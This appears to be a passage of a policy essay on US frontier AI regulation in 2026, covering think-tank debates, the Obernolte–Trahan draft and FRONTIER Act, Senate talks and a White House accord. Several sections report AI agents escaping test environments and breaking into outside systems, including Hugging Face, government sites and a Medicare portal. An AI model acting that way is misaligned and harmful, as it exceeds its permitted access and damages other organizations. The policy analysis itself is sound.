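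But Trump had signed an order creating a formal process ten days before Lutnick's letter, so having a process doesn't by itself prevent improvised controls. The agencies had not yet built the framework, which partly excuses the improvisation. Even a finished framework could not have stopped Lutnick, because the order left export powers untouched and gave companies no rights they could enforce in court. To restrain officials as well as companies, Congress would have to limit what officials could do outside the process.

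Sacks replied that a formal process would grow into licensing. His fear has some basis, because officials who run a review learn which models worry them and may want the power to stop one. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the NSA, an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator, decides which models the review covers. Companies would struggle to challenge such a decision when the threshold is secret. OpenAI's limited release also suggests that a voluntary step can become hard to refuse once officials ask for it.

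The events of 2026 fit his prediction only in part. Between early May and June 2, the proposed review became weaker with each version, from proof of safety to voluntary access for 90 days and then for 30. The only license requirement came from the 2018 export law, which Lutnick could have used even if Trump had never signed the order, so blocking the order would not have protected Anthropic from a license. Blocking it might have spared companies a standing review that a future president could make mandatory, but that danger is still hypothetical.

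Sacks accepted part of the case for acting. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that he conceded the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side". In May he predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, and he wanted to strengthen American systems rather than constrain American companies. Early access for trusted partners helps strengthen those systems, so given his prediction, he had a reason to support that part of the order. He disagreed with Wiles and Bessent mostly about whether the government should have a regular role in releases.

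A law could reduce both dangers by setting a deadline after which a developer may release its model unless officials give reasons for stopping it. Under a license, by contrast, a model stays off the market as long as officials fail to decide. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Sacks would probably still call that licensing. He would be right that it gives officials a veto, but Lutnick had already used a veto in June without any of those safeguards.

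## How think tanks and writers divided over testing in 2026

Think-tank writers argued all summer about Kevin Hassett's comparison with drug approval, though the White House had dropped it within a day. Most advocates of light-touch regulation still opposed licensing, as they had in 2023, but they no longer agreed on what the government could usefully do short of licensing.

### Leaving it to companies and courts

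Two days after Hassett spoke, Lyons (2026) argued against government vetting in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for AEI. Lyons accepts that models like Mythos pose "very clear risks", but he points out that Anthropic found the danger in its own tests and started Project Glasswing without being ordered to. He expects companies to keep policing themselves because they know their models best and have reputations to protect. Lawsuits would add to the pressure, and the industry would learn from each case which designs and uses cause injury. He admits that this would be "slower and messier" than licensing.

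Anthropic is a poor company to generalize from, since it had urged caution for years. The larger difficulty is with lawsuits. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, had explained it by early May in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his own newsletter. Suppose that Anthropic is worth $800 billion and that someone uses its model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage. The company could pay for at most 16 percent of the damage before it went bankrupt. Now suppose, to extend Ball's example, that a $20 billion safeguard would make such an attack one percentage point less likely:

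expected damage avoided: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion

expected loss the company avoids: 1% × $800 billion = $8 billion

The safeguard is worth more to the public than it costs, but the company would lose $12 billion by paying for it. Lyons's method works much better for harms that a company can afford to compensate.

### Are models like drugs?

Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market advocacy group, thought the FDA's approval process worked badly even for drugs. In *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he pointed out that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025, four fewer than the year before, even though the number of drugs in testing had grown from about 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000. He concluded that the FDA was too cautious, and that equally cautious officials would keep life-saving AI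 services off the market.

Those figures are weak evidence of excessive caution, because most experimental drugs fail in trials and many of the newer ones are years from an application. Marchand also leaves out the harm that caution has prevented. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. A dying patient can also choose to risk an unproven drug, whereas the victims of a cyberattack on a hospital never agreed to the release of the model used in it.

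Lyons credits a subtler objection to his AEI colleague Bronwyn Howell. Researchers can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but a model has to respond to an almost endless variety of requests, and nobody can estimate the odds of an unforeseen failure. His example is hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as facts, which developers still can't eliminate or fully predict. He thinks a government certificate would therefore offer "at most a false sense of security".

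This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe. It is weaker against testing for one dangerous ability, because testers needn't foresee every conversation to learn whether a model can break into a bank's network. Drugs also differ less from models than Lyons suggests, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA never reviewed.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute has also warned of "a false sense of security" in an undated article on the website of Encode, an advocacy group. He doubts that laboratory tests can show much about a technology with so many uses, and he wants developers to keep monitoring and modifying a model after its release. Developers of open models can't do that once they have published the weights.

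A review before release can also come too late. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face and government websites during the summer were still in development or testing. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of safety protocols for AI research. Their objection is as serious as Lyons's. Light-touch advocates would probably like their remedy even less than a review before release, though, because it would regulate work inside the laboratory.

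### Measurement without permission

James Pethokoukis, also of AEI, reacted to the idea of an FDA for AI with "Yikes". But Pethokoukis (2026), *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, proposed a form of measurement instead. With a report card, officials or someone else grade a model and the developer decides what to do about the grade, whereas a permission slip lets officials decide whether the developer may release the model.

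Pethokoukis thought it hardly mattered for policy whether Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do, because the model had already changed the politics. In his subtitle he insisted that the model had not changed "the right answer". He could support a report card that was voluntary for developers without taking back anything he had said in 2023, when he praised Andreessen's manifesto. But published grades would suit some abilities better than others, because an attacker could use a high score for weapons knowledge to choose a model.

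*The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026), an essay for the Civitas Institute, went further and considered mandatory vetting, on three conditions. Kevin Frazier and Ball had previously proposed voluntary "kick the tires" testing through CAISI, according to Lawfare. Frazier directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas and holds posts at Cato and the Abundance Institute, so he was already part of the light-touch camp.

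Congress would have to authorize it. Frazier argues that the Defense Production Act gives the president no such power, and cites Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 case that struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. CAISI would also need more money and expert staff. The law should include expiry dates and regular reviews, so that officials do not keep testing for "yesterday's threat models".

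Frazier writes that "Congress must pass a new law to establish a mandatory vetting process." This could mean that Congress should require vetting, or only that no one else has the authority to require it. Unlike Lyons, he doesn't rule out mandatory vetting on either reading. He thinks ordinary people can wait for the best hacking tools but can't do without working hospitals and dams. He also cites a 2025 inspector general's report that the Navy had made "minimal progress" in fixing its cyber weaknesses.

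In a Cato Institute post two months earlier, Frazier and Jennifer Huddleston had attacked Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill as a departure from the light-touch approach. AlterNet's *'Make users numb'* quotes them as calling the 291-page draft "a kitchen sink of internet and AI regulation". Someone could make that complaint and still support a narrow law on dangerous models, so the two pieces don't show that Frazier changed his mind between March and May.

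### Dean Ball's path

Ball, a former research fellow at the Mercatus Center, attacked SB 1047 in a February 2024 essay titled "California's Effort to Strangle AI". In another early essay, "Here's What I Think We Should Do", published on Hyperdimensional, he wrote that "we do not yet know enough about AI catastrophic risk" to impose top-down controls on models.

Ball's view had shifted before he entered government. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which he co-wrote before joining the White House, argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Such a law can cover what a company does before it releases anything, and MacCarthy and Beier say the harms of summer 2026 occurred at that stage. The paper came out on July 7, 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Mythos can't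 explain Ball's acceptance of some regulation. He spent five months in the White House, according to 80,000 Hours, and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation.

In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball writes that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including rules on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and addictive design. His one exception is catastrophic risk, by which he means people using AI to do enormous damage. He argues that the harm would be terrible, that defense is a basic purpose of the state, and that companies have too little incentive to prevent losses larger than they could pay. His fourth reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that security agencies will get involved whatever libertarians say. He fears they will try to keep the best AI for themselves, and he would rather define a limited role for them early.

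He accused libertarians of having "mostly defaulted to denying that the catastrophic risks exist". That was unfair to Lyons, who wrote the same week that the risks of powerful AI "are real", though Lyons proposed little to address the largest ones.

Ball remains skeptical that AI will cause human extinction. In a Hyperdimensional reply to a reader he addressed as Congressman Beyer, he argued that researchers have made more progress on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) than many expected. He also argued that no single system can know everything, because useful information is scattered among companies that will refuse to share it. He thinks intelligence is very valuable for solving practical problems, but not infinitely so. His one concession was that an AI might plausibly design a biological weapon capable of wiping out humanity. That weakens his distinction between catastrophic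 and existential risk, although the same biosecurity measures would help against both.

On June 19, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that Ball would lead a new policy team at OpenAI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball explained that AI companies had become a new center of power and that he couldn't understand them well from outside. He kept the right to publish his own views.

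A week later, Ball argued that models earn their high margins only in the few months before competitors catch up. He wrote that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a model leads the market for four months, a one-month review uses up a quarter of that time, unless its rivals have to wait too. The point is fair, but it also suited his future employer, which had just limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Ball had already argued for limited regulation before he took the job.

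### Private auditors

Ball wants private bodies to act as intermediaries between the government and the AI companies, an idea he takes mainly from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. She thinks a country should decide how much catastrophic risk to tolerate through democratic politics. She sees how to test whether a model stays within that limit as a technical question, and would leave it to competing private organizations that answer to a public authority.

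*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout 2026) explains how such a system would work. The government sets safety goals and licenses verifiers to check whether AI systems meet them. A developer that opts in gets a certificate, which helps its reputation and may protect it from some lawsuits. The developer needs a new certificate when its AI system changes.

Stout shares Ball's dislike of broad regulation but is unconvinced. Verifiers would need access to companies' private systems and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates, so the state would still be heavily involved. Developers would also pay the verifiers, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. If verifiers competed for business, a developer might look for the most lenient one, just as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could take their mortgage securities to whichever agency offered the best rating.

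Ball mainly wants to keep technical judgments away from politicians, and private auditors could help with that even if they don't shrink the state. But private auditing would need a capable CAISI, because a public authority could catch a lenient auditor only if it had experts able to repeat some of the tests.

Stout would rather control access to the most dangerous abilities. Companies could watch for unusual patterns of use and check the identity of customers who want those abilities, as banks do with new clients. This is more precise than approving whole models. But someone still has to test a model to find out which of its abilities are dangerous, and identity checks can't limit access once a developer has published the weights.

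### Secret standards

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic changed how writers who favored light regulation used the comparison between AI and drug regulation. In May, they had cited the FDA as an example to avoid. In *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional on June 16, Ball cited the FDA to show what the White House process lacked.

Ball imagines a country with no FDA, where a company makes a drug that cures a major cancer but kills at a slightly higher dose. The government offers a voluntary safety review. The company skips it, having done its own study, and a few patients end up in the hospital. Officials then ban the drug indefinitely, without making clear what would satisfy them. The real FDA can reject a drug only for reasons set out in law. It must explain its decision in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. Ball wants Congress to pass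 a law that restrains officials as well as companies, though he says he doesn't want an FDA for AI.

A month later, Juan Londoño reached a similar conclusion for Cato in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026). He still calls drug-style approval "deeply flawed", but he argues that it at least guarantees due process, and he calls the White House's informal system "a licensing system in disguise". He asks Congress for a "statutorily bound regime" that covers only significant risks. Cato had opposed a "permissioned" approach in 2024, so this is a change in the policy instrument, although he doesn't specify whether officials could block a release.

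The change comes more from Cato's old distrust of government power than from new alarm about AI. Inserra (2024) had argued in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* that regulation endangered speech. ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026) summarizes a Cato post from May that raises the same concern. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, also feared that an administration able to hold up a model could "extract concessions" from its developer.

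In July, Will Rinehart of AEI wrote in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) that a frontier model now counts as secure "when the government says so". Ball thought even officials didn't know the standard, writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed".

People who wanted stronger rules made the same complaint. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, criticizes ad hoc decisions that at least look political and concludes that vetting should be mandatory. Winter and Bullock had already warned in April that an unprepared government might regulate incompetently, "harming industry without helping the public".

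Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. Schools keep an exam secret until the day but publish the syllabus and the rules for appeals. Officials could do much the same with a cyber benchmark.

### The same authors in 2023 and 2026

Adam Thierer of R Street seems to have moved least. In March 2026 he said that Blackburn's draft contained "countless new mandates" and "even flirts with the idea of nationalization of AI labs", according to McGarry (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*. He also objected to the draft's "open-ended liability provisions". This objection is in slight tension with permissionless innovation, which relies on liability after harm, though one can support ordinary lawsuits and oppose unlimited ones. His statement doesn't address voluntary testing,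 so it is unclear whether he would accept it.

Tyler Cowen, the faculty director of Mercatus, argued in March 2023 that nobody could foresee where AI would lead and that America should go ahead. In his spring essay, Ball quotes Cowen as wanting "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that give governments some control over AI, "but not too much". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation had less to change in his position, because he had called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in Politico in May 2023.

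| Author | Earlier position | Position in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer, R Street | June 2023: soft law and some weapons accords; no pause | March: against Blackburn's mandates and liability rules | Little visible |
| Chilson, Abundance Institute | March 2024: against compute reporting under the Defense Production Act | March: praises the White House framework. May: questions the workload of a 90-day review | Little visible |
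| Pethokoukis, AEI | After October 2023: agrees with Andreessen's manifesto | May: a report card, no permission | Proposes measurement |
| Cato staff | March 2024: Huddleston opposes a "permissioned" approach | July: Londoño wants a narrow process set by law | Accepts a new statute |
| Cowen, Mercatus | March 2023: go ahead | By early May: some government control | Accepts limited control |
| Ball | February 2024: against SB 1047 | May and June: private auditors under public oversight | Accepts regulation of catastrophic risk |

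These writers gave different reasons for their positions. Frazier cited evidence about the models, especially British tests indicating that Mythos and GPT-5.5 could help an unsophisticated attacker carry out extensive cyberattacks. Londoño cited the government's treatment of Anthropic, which he said made a law "more urgent". Pethokoukis denied that Mythos had changed what the right policy was.

Ball says that little about AI's technical progress has surprised him, and that dangerous cyber abilities arrived roughly when he expected. He denies that he is secretly seeking regulatory capture or is a "closet EA", a secret supporter of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. By November, he was predicting in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026) that AI would soon gain another ability that, like hacking, has both good and harmful uses, and that governments would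 make much of their AI policy in a hurry.

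## Federal bills and the White House accord of 2026

A few members of Congress drafted bills on frontier models. The bills would override some state AI laws and, in exchange, impose federal duties on the largest developers to address catastrophic risk. The moratorium of 2025 had offered no such trade. Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026, but President Trump and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the end of September.

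### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary review, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* traces most of the draft's safety duties to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They would face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

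Obernolte and Trahan added a new kind of inspector, the independent verification organization. Every large developer would have to hire one of these federally licensed private bodies. Every six months it would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, whereas the Illinois audits check only whether a company follows its own plan. Dean Ball had been recommending much the same arrangement. The organization could not make a developer take its advice, but a Trahan aide said the final bill would change that, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

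CAISI would have licensed the verifiers and tested models itself. The draft would have made CAISI permanent and authorized $100 million a year for it, nearly seven times its current $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. CAISI could also have paid technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for staff.

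In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the three state safety laws and displace others, such as a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and injured people could still sue. But development and use are hard to separate. A state law on chatbots for children concerns a product in use, yet a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

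Preemption drew criticism from several sides. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor of state protection into a ceiling. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", but some senior Republicans thought the clause was too narrow. Transformer judged the draft the best AI safety bill yet but doubted that it would advance, partly because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms.

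A week after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published a commentary on the draft bill. LawAI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but recommended against passing it as written. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

### What the FRONTIER Act changed

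Obernolte and Trahan came close to following that advice. On July 23, they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees. They kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped many other provisions, including funding for CAISI, whistleblower protections and a rule on announcing layoffs caused by AI. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license the verifiers.

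The sponsors also changed how they measured a company's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the one below:

- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety plan, register, and pay for a yearly audit.
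- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years, must also retain a licensed verifier.

Spending is a better indicator than revenue of who can build a dangerous model. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion over three years would have escaped the June draft, since even its lowest tier required $50 million in annual revenue. Under the July bill it counts as large. Investors have less reason to welcome this change, because Andreessen Horowitz hopes that start-ups like this will challenge the leaders. But the laboratory would not need a verifier, and a company that spends $500 million a year on AI can afford an audit.

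The standard that verifiers would apply is unusual. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of each. Suppose a model promises $20 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe in question would cost $1 trillion. The safeguards would be acceptable as long as the probability of catastrophe stayed below:

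$20 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 2%

This is much more permissive than the precautionary principle, since it would allow a 1 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. It also counts benefits in full, which addresses light-touch advocates' longstanding complaint that safety rules ignore what people lose when a product is delayed. The 2 percent figure is hard to apply because studies of uplift can't supply a probability of catastrophe, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

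The text seems to keep only part of the aide's promise about binding advice. A company has 14 days to say how it will respond to a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then has a week to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The Under Secretary receives the opinion. No clause directly requires the company to carry out the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules must cover circumstances "mandating corrective action". A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

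A verifier would lose its license if the models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had ignored it. That gives it a reason to be strict. But the bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The immunity may be necessary, since few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also removes the pressure from courts that light-touch advocates usually rely on.

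### Narrower preemption without an end date

The July bill narrows the proposed ban on state regulation of AI development. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States keep their laws on child safety and the use of AI, and general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's rule on training-data summaries would probably survive because it has little to do with catastrophe. The state's protections for whistleblowers in AI companies would probably survive too.

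But the sponsors removed the three-year limit, which Trahan's office had defended in June as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged". Without it, the federal rules on these three subjects would bind the states until Congress changed them, and the companies that benefit from the rules would have no reason to ask for changes.

The wording also leaves a gap below the threshold. The ban protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties fall only on developers above 10^26 operations. A company with a smaller model specialized in biology would owe nothing under the FRONTIER Act, and no state could make it disclose or audit its catastrophic risks. Governor Newsom had worried about just such models when he vetoed SB 1047. The Under Secretary could not close the gap, because the bill allows that official to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it. (The word "new" causes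 a different problem. A court might read it as sparing laws already on the books, although Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the existing ones.)

The bill appealed to at least some advocates of light-touch regulation. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation called it the most promising proposal to date because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. This approach allows methods to improve, but it means Congress cannot say in advance how strict the system will be.

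### A power to stop models, with limits

The largest addition in July let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike under licensing, a model stays on the market unless the Secretary acts. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

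The procedure has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary judgment. The developer must have a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order then requires written findings and lasts 90 days, with renewals only on fresh findings.

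Every order must state what would end it. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but no court may review a provisional order before a final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds.

The sponsors also made this the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. After the Fable affair, several writers who favored light-touch regulation had asked for a law that bound officials as well as companies, and this clause meets that request more directly than anything else in the bill.

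In June, the new procedure would have required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to give Anthropic an explanation and a list of conditions. But Anthropic got Fable back online 19 days after his letter, within the 45 days when no ordinary court challenge is possible. Lutnick had also relied on export law and the danger of foreign military users. An official could cite such a reason again to avoid the new procedure, and the courts would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the official's real reason.

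The power is weaker for open models, because an order binds the developer and anyone acting together with it, but not an unrelated person who has already downloaded the weights.

### The summer's incidents

The Hugging Face break-in, in which an agent running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a test, became public the same week the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, used the news to argue for the bill, saying that an incident of that kind "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

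The break-in helped make the case for the bill but is unlikely to have shaped its contents. The text is time-stamped July 22, and the two sponsors had published most of its ideas seven weeks earlier. The bill would also have required little disclosure. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, but the report would be confidential, and the developer would not have to tell the organization it had hacked. From 2028, Congress and the president would get an anonymized yearly summary, which the bill does not require anyone to publish.

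Later disclosures showed that OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, as Mascellino recounts. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they mattered politically because they turned one of the 2023 warnings, that a model could do something harmful nobody had asked it to do, into ordinary news. The FRONTIER Act covers the training and testing stage at which they happened, because its emergency powers and its verifiers cover a company's internal use of its models.

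### OpenAI's two proposals

OpenAI had begun to change its position before the Hugging Face break-in. In a policy blueprint published in early June, it proposed mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models. Transformer notes that, under the proposal, CAISI should not be able to "approve or block deployments". The proposal resembles James Pethokoukis's report card, except that companies could not opt out.

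On September 9 OpenAI went further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules before Congress adjourned, with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also wanted governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop. Thirteen months earlier he had written to Governor Newsom against rules that might drive start-ups out of California. Now he endorsed four more California bills, including one that would set up a process for designating independent safety assessors and another that would make suppliers of synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards.

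Lehane said that OpenAI had reconsidered some of these bills because of a "recent jump in capabilities". His explanation is plausible, and the June blueprint shows that the incidents cannot have been the only reason. But he also wanted developers to notify any organization whose systems their models had broken into during development or testing. That request clearly reflects the incidents, and it goes further than what the FRONTIER Act requires.

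He also wanted the federal rules to cover only a "handful" of laboratories. He argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power because frontier companies now write their own. Such rules would spare OpenAI's smaller rivals, but a critic who suspects regulatory capture could still object that OpenAI, as one of the laboratories covered, would have a large say in what counts as an adequate test.

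### The Senate talks

Two days after Lehane's post, Reuters reported that senators were drafting a bill that would give the government a stronger power than the House sponsors had proposed, letting it block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the report, which relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws. No text was public, and the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests.

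The negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz's involvement was surprising because he had proposed rescinding Biden's order in 2024, though it only required reports, and had led the Senate effort for a moratorium on state laws in 2025. He wrote on X that he was now working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

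A duty of care would bring back the standard at the center of SB 1047. Many of the people who now wanted one federal rule had welcomed that bill's veto. If the reports are accurate, supporters of preemption were now conceding far more for it than the $500 million in broadband money offered in June 2025.

It is harder to tell how far Cruz himself had moved. He had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and no source tied him personally to the power to block models. On September 29 he objected to a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would require developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release. Trump's order allowed at most 30 days of early access, and only if the developer agreed. Cruz was evidently willing to discuss a law against biological and nuclear catastrophe, but not to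 make early access compulsory on Warner's terms.

On September 16, Trahan and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House party leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

### The White House accord

Trump chose a different course. On September 29, the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill, he and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The others were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fills about a page. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

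1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and hears from the auditors directly.

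Banks and other large companies organize their risk controls in much the same way. The design is sensible, and it goes further than Trump's June order in its use of outside auditors and its attention to training. The clause on hacking is an unusually direct response to the summer's incidents.

The accord has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that hired a friendly auditor, or ignored a critical one, would face no penalty under the accord.

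David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as he had urged them to do all month, and he saw the accord as making a law less necessary. Amodei called it only "a start" and saw it as a first draft of a law. Both readings fit the text, since the signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Basu (2026) was more skeptical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describing the accord as Washington's decision to answer the worst run of AI safety failures so far with self-regulation. The skeptics' case grew stronger the same day, when the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from auditors might have caught this, but a company that ignores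 its own staff is also among the least likely to keep a promise no one can enforce. Lehane had supported the critics' argument three weeks earlier, when he wrote that faster AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

Musk and Zuckerberg had urged Trump not to sign the May draft on voluntary government review. By September they had accepted outside audits and board oversight, so in May they had probably objected more to the government's role than to scrutiny itself.

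| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; most duties begin at $500 million | Safety plan, incident reports, licensed verifier | Federal and state attorneys general; CAISI licenses verifiers | No state rules on model development for three years |
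| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Model and incident reports; then safety plan and audit; then licensed verifier | The same attorneys general; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | No new state duties in three subjects, with no end date |
| Senate draft, as reported in September | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty of care against catastrophic risk | Government could block a release, subject to court challenge | Overrides state AI laws |
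| White House accord, September | Six signatories | Four layers of internal and outside control | Nobody | None |

### After the accord

Work on federal bills continued after the accord. The bill that Anthropic had written, which leaked in October, would have displaced much state law. In December Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a bill that would license advanced models and leave stronger state laws in place. Each bill favored a different side of the trade that Obernolte and Trahan had attempted.

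After the midterm elections of November 3, Democrats no longer had to fear giving Republicans a success to campaign on, but very little time remained to pass a bill. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Members who want a quicker route often turn to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, sought that route in June for a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans. Her bill would place no duty on the companies that develop the models.

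## Which explanations fit the changes

Between July 2025 and September 2026, the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and several members of Congress each accepted some federal testing or other duties that they had earlier opposed or left out of their plans. The differences in timing and subject make it possible to test explanations for these changes. If new model abilities persuaded them, they should have changed position soon after those abilities appeared. If state laws were the cause, they should have changed position after the states acted and asked for federal preemption in return.

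Timing can rule out some explanations for a change in position, but so much happened at once in 2026 that it rarely proves which of the others is right. People's own accounts of their motives help, though most people prefer to give respectable reasons. Their opponents' accounts are weaker evidence unless documents support them.

### New evidence about what models can do

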